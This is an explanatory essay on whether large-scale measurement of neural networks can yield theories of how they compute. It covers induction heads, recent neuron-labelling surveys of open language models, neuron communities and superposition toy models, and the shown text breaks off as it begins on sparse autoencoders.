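# Can large-scale measurement of neural networks lead to theories of how they compute?

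## What is measured inside a neural network, and what would a theory add?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write the outline of the program and a procedure, called training, that adjusts the weights to make the program good at some task, such as predicting text or naming the objects in a photograph. The engineers do not choose the weights themselves, and they do not know beforehand what method the finished network will use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find that method by examining the inside of the network. Deep learning theory, a neighbouring field, is the study of why training produces the networks it does.

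Both fields have plenty of data. A computer running a network can store every number it computes, and by 2026 researchers and AI agents were surveying the neurons of whole models. It is less clear whether anyone can turn these measurements into theories of how trained networks compute. Which theories have people proposed so far, and how would anyone tell that one had succeeded? The answers depend a good deal on what "theory" means, so some terms need defining first.

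### Weights, activations and the transformer

The basic part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to the next. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

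Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss scores how far its outputs fall from the desired ones. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(next) = θ(now) − η ∇L(θ)

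Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. A training run repeats this update many thousands of times.

Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which runs through the entire network at that token's position in the text. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it rather than overwriting it.

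Each layer makes two additions. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, and each head computes a "query" for the current position and a "key" for every position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. This is how the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations when "baseball" occurs earlier in the text. The other addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately: it feeds the vector into a much wider row of neurons and converts their activations back into a vector of the original size. The neurons of a transformer are these hidden units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole layer, apart from a rescaling step, as

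h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) is the stream just after that layer's attention part has written to it. Since everything is addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the sum of all that heads and MLPs have written so far. That is what lets a researcher ask how much one particular head contributed. At the end the network converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next.

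### What researchers can record

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that the whole training process can be observed. An experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value at every step, and compute any statistic from them. The same input gives the same activations each time, apart from small rounding effects. An experimenter can also change any internal number during a computation and let the computation continue.

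A neuroscientist, by contrast, records only a sample of an animal's neurons through noisy instruments, and cannot rerun the animal's life from the same starting point with one thing changed. Some networks also have far fewer neurons than a brain. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, writes that the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000. That is few enough for a person to study one by one, and it is possible because image networks of this kind reuse the same weights at every location in the picture.

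In practice the access has gaps, because developers of large models save only occasional snapshots of training, called checkpoints. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to study an event early in training but found only one public family of models, Pythia, with early enough checkpoints. The first checkpoint of another family, OLMo, came after 4 billion tokens, when the event was probably over.

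Complete access to a network also does not guarantee an explanation of how it works. Biologists have mapped all the neurons of the tiny worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that the map alone was not enough to describe how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

### One small circuit

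If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and then "Ada" again some pages later, a language model will give "Lovelace" a high probability as the next token. It can do the same with repeated strings of random tokens that were not in its training data, so memorization of famous names cannot fully explain the prediction.

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues worked out how a very small transformer, with two attention layers and no MLPs, predicts "Lovelace" after a second "Ada". Barez and colleagues use this example to illustrate the field's main concepts. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the residual stream at "Lovelace" contains the information that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, compares the current token with the information stored at earlier positions, finds the match at "Lovelace",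 and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

The information "the preceding token was Ada" is an example of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers dispute the exact definition. Barez and colleagues require a pattern in the activations that correlates with the property and affects the network's behaviour when changed. Some features in image networks are easier to picture because single neurons respond to them; Olah's talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions detectors for cars, curves and floppy ears. The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable task. To check that the circuit performs the task, an experimenter can ablate the induction head, which means switching it off or replacing its output with something uninformative. In the small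 attention-only models, ablating induction heads damages the network's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The same principle applies in larger models, with MLPs and dozens of layers, but the details are messier.

### A catalogue, a law, a mechanism and a theory

Research on induction heads has by now produced four rather different things, and people are apt to call any of them "understanding".

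One kind of result is a catalogue of measurements for each part of a network. For example, researchers can feed a network a random sequence of, say, 50 tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention a given head pays to the token that followed its first occurrence. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, which a computer can calculate for every head at every checkpoint. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports a head-by-head screening of this general kind for three models with roughly one billion parameters. The ability to continue repeated sequences appeared early in training, after about 6 billion tokens in one model and 10 billion in another. But the heads responsible for it kept changing over the rest of training, and some of the dominant ones lost the pattern altogether. Measurements of the finished models alone would have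 missed these changes, but the catalogue doesn't explain why they happened.

An empirical law is a regularity among measured quantities, stated without saying why it holds. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with different batch sizes B (the number of texts per update) and context sizes C (the length of each text in tokens), and fitted a formula for the number of updates after which induction heads appear:

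U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or roughly 570,000

For batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. Predicted and observed emergence points, counted in tokens, correlate at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size did not matter. This is a good law because it predicts the emergence point before training begins, using only batch size and text length. However, the exponents were fitted to data, and the formula doesn't explain why they are 0.37 and 0.62.

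The account of the two heads is mechanistic because it identifies the parts, what each one does, and how they combine to produce the behaviour. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace this style of explanation to the life sciences, where researchers break a capacity down into simpler functions (decomposition) and then find the part that performs each one (localisation). Such an account explains how a particular network works, but not why or when training produces that mechanism.

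Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) present a small explanatory theory in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their network receives a list of N items, each followed by a label, then one of the items again, and must output that item's label. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training can move the weights along only 19 independent directions, however large the network is. In experiments, only three of these directions mattered, and together they make up an induction head. Freezing the other 16 made the head form slightly faster.

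They could then derive the order in which the parts of the network learn. An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the list. This average contains a faint trace of the correct label, so the output stage learns to copy whatever attention returns, which takes time proportional to N. The second layer benefits from attending to the correct label only after this has happened, and because its learning signal is so weak, learning to do so takes time proportional to N². The first layer's attention sharpens last, and does so quickly once the other two parts are in place. Doubling the length of a long list should therefore roughly quadruple the time until an induction head appears, and training runs on the simplified network matched this prediction.

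This theory explains much more than Aoyama and colleagues' formula does, but it does not explain the formula itself. In the theory, a longer context delays the induction head, whereas in the fitted law, doubling the context size cuts the number of updates needed for one to emerge by about a third. They probably disagree because the theory's task has only one question per list, however long the list is, while a model training on ordinary text learns from a prediction at every token, so longer texts provide more signal per update. Counted in tokens instead of updates, emergence does come later with longer contexts, but only by about 30 percent per doubling. The theory also assumes that the weights start at exactly zero, that the inputs do not overlap at all, and that the question always concerns the last item on the list. It does explain this simplified case, but nobody has yet extended it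 to the networks that the law describes.

### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

Writers on this subject often cite the history of astronomy, which Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount in *Why We Care About Understanding*. Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets with unprecedented precision. Johannes Kepler compressed the records into three laws: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, they sweep out equal areas in equal times, and those farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. Kepler could use these laws to predict positions to a small fraction of a degree, but he could not explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton explained it with general laws of motion and gravitation that also covered moons and comets.

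Brahe's tables are a catalogue, Kepler's laws are empirical laws, and Newton's mechanics is an explanatory theory. The mechanistic account resembles physiology more than astronomy. It has no counterpart among these because a planet has no working parts that affect its orbit.

The comparison can also mislead because Newton had to discover the law of gravitation, whereas the equations that govern a network are already in the training code. Simon and colleagues rightly emphasize this advantage, but having the equations is not enough. The update rule given earlier is exact and complete, yet nobody could guess from looking at it that induction heads will form. A theory would work out the rule's consequences at a level of detail that a person can use.

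Nothing guarantees that the consequences are simple, either. The solar system was a lucky case because it has only a few planets and a Sun so heavy that each orbit is very nearly an ellipse. Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding comes in short principles partly because people have to demonstrate what they know and teach it to others. A system trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, and they expect it to end up with "high predictive power coupled with illegible complexity". Simon and colleagues agree that complexity is the main obstacle, but think it conceals regularities that mathematics can capture. The two positions can be reconciled, because Queloz and Beckmann are writing about what a network has learned, while Simon and colleagues are writing mostly about the process of learning and its coarse statistics. A simple process can have a very complicated product, as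 natural selection does in the anatomy of living things.

### Levels of explanation

Explanations of the same network can also differ in level. The standard scheme comes from the vision scientist David Marr, and He and colleagues illustrate it with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers in decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry. At the implementation level, gears or silicon circuits carry out the steps. Many algorithms can compute the same sum, and each can run on many devices.

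At the computational level, the induction circuit continues a sequence that has occurred before. Its algorithm tags each token with its predecessor, searches for a tag that matches the current token, and copies the token with that tag. Its implementation is a particular set of heads with particular weights. This distinction makes the turnover of heads during training less puzzling, because the implementation can change while the computation stays the same.

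Engineers built the hardware that language models run on and chose the loss used to train them, so they have some knowledge of the models at the bottom and top levels of description. Keller and Eisenmann observe that this knowledge has not been enough to predict what the models can do. Training rewarded predicting the next token, but we can infer little from that about which problems a network solves along the way. In 2024, He and colleagues judged that most interpretability research addressed implementation, with some work on algorithms and rather little on the computational level.

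Simon and colleagues compare three ways of studying neural networks to three sciences. The study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is like psychology. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies circuits and features, is like biology. Physics would be what they call learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training and its overall results. They suggest that the three correspond roughly to Marr's levels, with physics at the bottom. The match is only rough because Marr's levels describe a finished device and don't cover how it came to be that way, which is the main subject of learning mechanics.

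## What have surveys of all a network's neurons found?

The most direct way to catalogue a language model is to list its neurons and describe what each one does. Large models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, too many to describe by hand, so researchers use other language models for most of the work. The results have changed a great deal in three years, partly because researchers have studied different models and partly because they have counted differently.

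### The surveys of 2023

Two results from 2023 helped turn the field away from studying single neurons. A team at OpenAI had one language model write descriptions of the neurons in another, then scored the descriptions automatically. By the team's most lenient measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable. At Anthropic, raters scored neurons from a small one-layer transformer from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by Goodfire, the AI company where he now works.

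*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) describes a recent labelling system from the research organisation Transluce. A program collects the passages on which a neuron has its highest activations, and a model reads them and proposes several descriptions. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict the neuron's activations, and the description that yields the best predictions becomes the label. A low score for these predictions can mean that the neuron responds to many unrelated things or that the labelling model missed the pattern, and a figure like 1.7 percent does not distinguish between these explanations.

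### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata now describes almost the opposite. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

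A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x instead of one, passes the first through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the two:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two sets of weights. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can go with different kinds of text. Counting the signs separately is therefore reasonable, but it raises the figure, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each instead of one neuron with two jobs.

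The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata mentions a Donald Trump neuron that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people around Trump, and a Titanic neuron that responds more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. In his experience, including weaker activations adds related things more often than it makes a neuron unintelligible. Raters can set the cutoff in different ways. If a rater takes the top 1 percent of tokens for every neuron, the sample will include many weak activations for a neuron whose main subject comes up once in a million tokens. A cutoff at, say, half of each neuron's maximum activation avoids this, but then some neurons contribute much more text than others.

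Raters also have to decide what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one. A crude tool can also make a neuron appear to have a second function when it doesn't. One tool looked only at the text before each activation, so it listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron that were often just places where the next word was "boat". In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He treats all these numbers as rough, and says he kept one in the essay mainly because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent combines the effects of newer models, better tools and a different standard of success. Separating these effects would require applying both standards to the same neurons.

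Cammarata is more interested in why different things share a neuron than in the percentage. He attributes it to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron adds new patterns during training that branch off from the one it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call these unrelated. He thinks researchers, himself included, misread the classic examples from image models in much the same way.

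*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press reports, summarizes reactions to the essay collected by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Both replies date from October, before Goodfire had published its technical study. Potts's first point was fair at the time, since the percentages came from preliminary audits. His second point applies even with better data, because a perfect label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Cammarata himself told the magazine that how much combinations of neurons matter remains an open question.

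Some neurons fit his description badly. *DUNE* (2026), which studies a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, shows three from one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. It is hard to see any of these mixtures as a pattern and its offshoots. Three examples from a model less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3-32B cannot refute the estimate of 90 percent for that model. But the third neuron scored 0.93 out of 1 on an automated test of its description, so a high score on such a test does not guarantee that a neuron has a single function.

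### AI agents as measuring instruments

Goodfire's technical study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues examined what the model uses each neuron for, whereas earlier surveys mostly covered what kinds of text activate it. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used it, then grouped these small circuits into clusters, which they call modes. Two passages on quite different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that affected the model far more than the others. Some had more, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode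 for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Unlike the older labelling systems, which worked from a fixed set of passages, the agents could run experiments. To test a description, Tigges and colleagues gave it to a judge model and set three tasks:

- In the detection test, the judge predicts whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
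- In the simulation test, the experimenters ablate the neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back the activations that the judge predicts token by token. For strong activations, this recovered 73 percent of the damage that could be restored.
- In the synthesis test, a model writes new text meant to activate the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

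The detection test is the easiest of the three. If a neuron responded only to Denver's sports teams, the description "Colorado" would still separate its passages from random ones well. Simulation is harder, because the predicted activations have to be good enough for the rest of the network to use. The synthesis result is impressive because the description has to identify what the neuron responds to most, and a vague one would be unlikely to produce a record activation. But synthesis doesn't test how well the description fits the neuron's weaker activations.

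All such scores need a comparison with something that should not be interpretable. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for both kinds of network, so a good score can come from the text or the labelling model even when the network has learned nothing. One suitable control is a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted mixture of the neurons in a layer. If random mixtures had modes as tidy as those of real neurons, the tidiness would not be specific to neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of modes.

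However, the scores depend on how a network is built. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied an automated description test to a small transformer that lets only its strongest activations through. Its neurons averaged 0.866, which was 43 percent higher than the neurons of an ordinary network with the same loss, so the ordinary network must have averaged about 0.61. The neurons of a standard network therefore don't always score well on these tests, at least when the network is small.

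### How many neurons does one prediction need?

The descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters whether the model needs the weak ones. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations on each run of the model, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. This left 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The model therefore depends mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe, so the argument over thresholds matters somewhat less.

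The same post reports an attempt to repeat the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Its authors fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models (models without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number of neurons per token nevertheless went up in every family:

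| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The number of neurons needed can rise while the share falls, because larger models have more neurons. The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons, of which 37.9 percent, or 14,000, are needed. The largest has about 1.3 million, of which 21.5 percent, or 286,000, are needed. The total is 36 times larger, while the share is lower by less than half.

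As models grow, a smaller share of their neurons matters on each token, so a typical neuron matters on fewer tokens. This fits the idea that neurons become more specialized, which should make each one easier to label. But the number of neurons involved in any single prediction rises, and a list of 286,000 labelled neurons explains very little about one token, even if every label is right. Cammarata could therefore be right about individual neurons even if whole predictions get harder to explain as models grow. Some of the increase in number is less interesting, because larger models usually have more layers and start from a lower loss, which makes a 2.9 percent rise a stricter limit in absolute terms.

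inneratom-ai also found two reasons to be careful with the original result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and the original test left it untouched. Once the shared expert counts as well, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. (If one ranks all the active neurons together and keeps the strongest, 12 percent are enough.) The second reason concerns the router. Expert neurons look selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but they only ever receive the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness there came from the sorting. The router in Goodfire's model depends much less on what the token is, so the same may not hold for it, and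 nobody has yet reported the check. Nor does the replication test the figure of 90 percent, for which its authors plan a separate labelling study.

Another worry is the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) returns to the original reasons for interpretability research, including that models behave in unexpected and sometimes harmful ways in situations outside their training data. A small average rise in loss is weak evidence about such situations, because the average would barely move if weak activations mattered a great deal on one token in 10,000 and hardly at all elsewhere.

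### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's output is much simpler than its input. Many kinds of text may activate a neuron, but on every token it can only add a × w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's fixed vector and a is its activation, which can be positive or negative.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this fact to look again at polysemantic neurons. They read the vector w with a tool called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement behind it: nudge the residual stream at some layer ℓ, record how the final layer moves, and average over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J(ℓ). Multiplying by U, the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for tokens, gives the typical effect of a neuron's output on each possible next token:

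s = U J(ℓ) w

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, promotes the word "John" in the model's output when it activates on two prompts about unrelated subjects. One prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and the other is about the fourth Gospel, which tradition ascribes to John. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

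Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if one moves it to most other layers. Facts were spread out but still readable, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

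Shone and Dunlap's 1 percent and Cammarata's 2 to 4 percent measure different things. Shone and Dunlap count cases in which one contribution carries two concepts, so they may not count a neuron that promotes one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative. The J-lens also averages over prompts and describes every output by its effect on tokens, so it could miss an output that only activates a particular neuron in a later layer, in a particular context. Still, the John neuron is strong evidence that the 2023 surveys, which looked at inputs, would have called some quite orderly neurons incoherent.

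In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

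A much cruder survey covers every neuron in a model. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, prompting the model each time with "Who are you?" About 4 percent of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) described the model as someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The experiment adds the neuron's output vector at up to 1.25 times the typical length of the entire residual stream, so it measures what a neuron's direction can do to the model at extreme strengths, which may be far from what the neuron does in normal use. The results are also somewhat unstable, since 536 of 580 clear personas reappeared when the project ran them again in different batches. Surveys on this scale are now cheap to run, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did all the labelling in this one, and no human has checked the labels, so its error rate is unknown.

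### Neurons that work in groups

The surveys so far take neurons one at a time. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for groups that a model uses together again and again. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and scored every neuron at the last token of each prompt by

score = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ | x) / ∂h |

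where h is the neuron's activation, x the prompt and ŷ the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much the prediction depends on the neuron. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together far more often than their separate frequencies would suggest, and let a clustering algorithm divide the resulting graph into communities.

They then tested each community on new prompts. A community is necessary if removing it changes the prediction substantially. It is sufficient if the prediction survives when the experimenters remove nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. They leave only the community and a few neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts. To measure the change, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original probabilities p and the new probabilities q,

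D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

which is zero when nothing has changed. One community consists of six neurons in six different layers that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing these six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping only these six and four of the generally important neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Few results in the field isolate a behaviour so cleanly.

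The method found thousands of communities, for tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are", closing parentheses, copying a file name from earlier in the text, and addition. But they cover only a small part of what the model does. On 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts, at least one community of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. If the same community has to account for at least 12 layers, the figure drops to 3.3 percent. Of the communities that an AI model classified, the largest class, at 42 percent, completes common phrases like "make up", and only 4 percent perform retrieval or computation. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect some computations, so 10.3 percent is not an upper limit. For instance, it analyzes only the last token, so it would miss a sum in which some neurons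 read the numbers at earlier positions.

### What the labels leave out

The "an" community also exposes a weakness in surveys of single neurons. In tests that kept only the community and the generally important neurons, the strongest of the six could produce most of the community's effect alone. Yet removing it, or any other single member, changed almost nothing, because the rest compensated. An experimenter who ablated these neurons one by one would conclude that none of them mattered. But in the community that copies names from earlier text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A label such as "promotes words that begin with a vowel" could be accurate for either kind of neuron, so it would not show whether others can compensate for its loss.

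Labels can also wrongly suggest that a behavior happens only in the labeled neurons. Other researchers had identified small sets of neurons whose activity predicts when a model will hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination well. However, in tests on Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly with neurons the procedure had not selected, and the selection changed somewhat when the researchers resampled the data. The selected neurons were not the only place where hallucination happens.

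All these surveys cover MLP neurons and leave out attention heads. A catalogue of a finished model also doesn't explain why training produced these neurons and groups. Recursive generalization is one proposed explanation. Cammarata says it has held up wherever he has watched neurons grow, but the percentages in his audit don't test it. For groups, Shilov and colleagues guess that a model may reserve a few neurons for computations that it uses often and that must be exactly right, such as grammatical agreement, because this keeps other functions from interfering. They did not test the idea, and their data would be a poor test because their method finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones.

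## What are the basic units of computation: neurons, directions or parts of the weights?

Surveying neurons means assuming that they are the parts worth describing, and many researchers have doubted this. A layer's activations form a vector. Researchers can split this vector into its entries, which in an MLP are the neurons, or into directions that combine many entries. They can instead split the weights that produce the activations. Each choice reflects a different theory of how networks store and use information.

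The individual entries of a residual stream vector are a poor choice of basic unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider multiplying every residual stream vector by an invertible matrix M and cancelling the change with M⁻¹ in the weights that come next. The network still computes the same function, but every entry of the vector means something different. The hidden units of an MLP are less arbitrary, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately and the change would not cancel out. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

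### More features than dimensions

Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis that would explain them. It holds that networks represent features as directions and have more features than dimensions. The directions then have to overlap, and many neurons contribute to several features. In a space of m dimensions, only m directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too.

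Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in a toy model, a tiny network whose features the experimenters choose themselves. It compresses a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers, then reconstructs the original:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, and b is a list of constants. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the loss

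L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

When a model is trained to represent five features in two dimensions and the features are dense, meaning rarely zero, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If the features are sparse enough, it keeps all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

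A little arithmetic explains the pentagon. Let the five directions have length 1, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. Each entry of WᵀW is then the cosine of the angle between two directions: 1 for a feature with itself, cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours and cos 144° = −0.809 for the others. When only the first feature is active and b is zero,

WᵀW x = (1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309)

x′ = (1, 0.309, 0, 0, 0.309)

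ReLU removes the two large negative errors, leaving only the interference between neighbours. With equal importances, the loss is 2 × 0.309², or 0.19. A model that stores only two of the five features has a loss of 0 when one of those two is active and 1 when any other is. Its average loss is 0.6, about three times the pentagon's. Without ReLU, the pentagon's loss would be 1.5, and shortening the directions could reduce that only to 0.6, so a purely linear model gains nothing from storing the extra features.

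The pentagon fails badly when two features that are not neighbours are active together. For x = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), the output is (0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0, 0), so the absent feature between them gets about three times the value of either active feature. This is rare when features are sparse. If each feature is active 1 percent of the time, only about 2 percent of inputs with at least one active feature have two or more. If each is active 50 percent of the time, that share rises to 84 percent.

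Larger versions behave the same way. With 20 features and five dimensions, a linear model always keeps the five most important features. The ReLU model does the same on dense data, but as the features become sparser it represents more of them, at first in pairs with opposite directions. The less important features are the first to share dimensions.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that superposition occurs in large networks, because the experimenters supplied features that were sparse and independent of one another. Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear how much of the toy model carries over.

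### Storing is cheaper than computing

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks on a task that takes more computation than reconstructing a stored list, which was to compute the absolute values of sparse features. They found that the small circuits for this task could overlap as well. They suggested that a trained network may be a noisy approximation of a much larger one with a separate neuron for every feature.

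Two theoretical papers from 2024 examine how few neurons a network needs to compute many outputs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, constructed a one-layer network that receives m yes-or-no features, few of them true at once, and computes the logical AND of every pair. There are about m²/2 pairs, but the network needs only on the order of m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, considered tasks in which someone first picks which k outputs the network should compute, for example k particular pairs. The weights must encode that choice, which takes on the order of k log k parameters. Since n neurons connected to n others have about n² weights, the network needs at least roughly √(k log k) neurons. Storing k features without computing anything from them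 takes only about log k dimensions.

A layer can store exponentially many features but can compute only about n² freely chosen ones, where n is its width. Because of this gap, superposition might be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that interference everywhere would add too much noise, that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains, and that the stream needs compression much more. She restricts the claim to well-trained networks near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

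The dimensions of real models support her point about the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, and all of them write into a stream of 4,096 numbers. Their output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron represented only one feature. Finding such neurons is therefore not evidence against superposition in the residual stream. The theory of superposition could be right about the stream and still fail to explain polysemantic neurons.

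### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right theory, each activation vector a is the sum of a few directions from a long list:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F, with most of the f's equal to zero

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for this list. In its simplest form it computes

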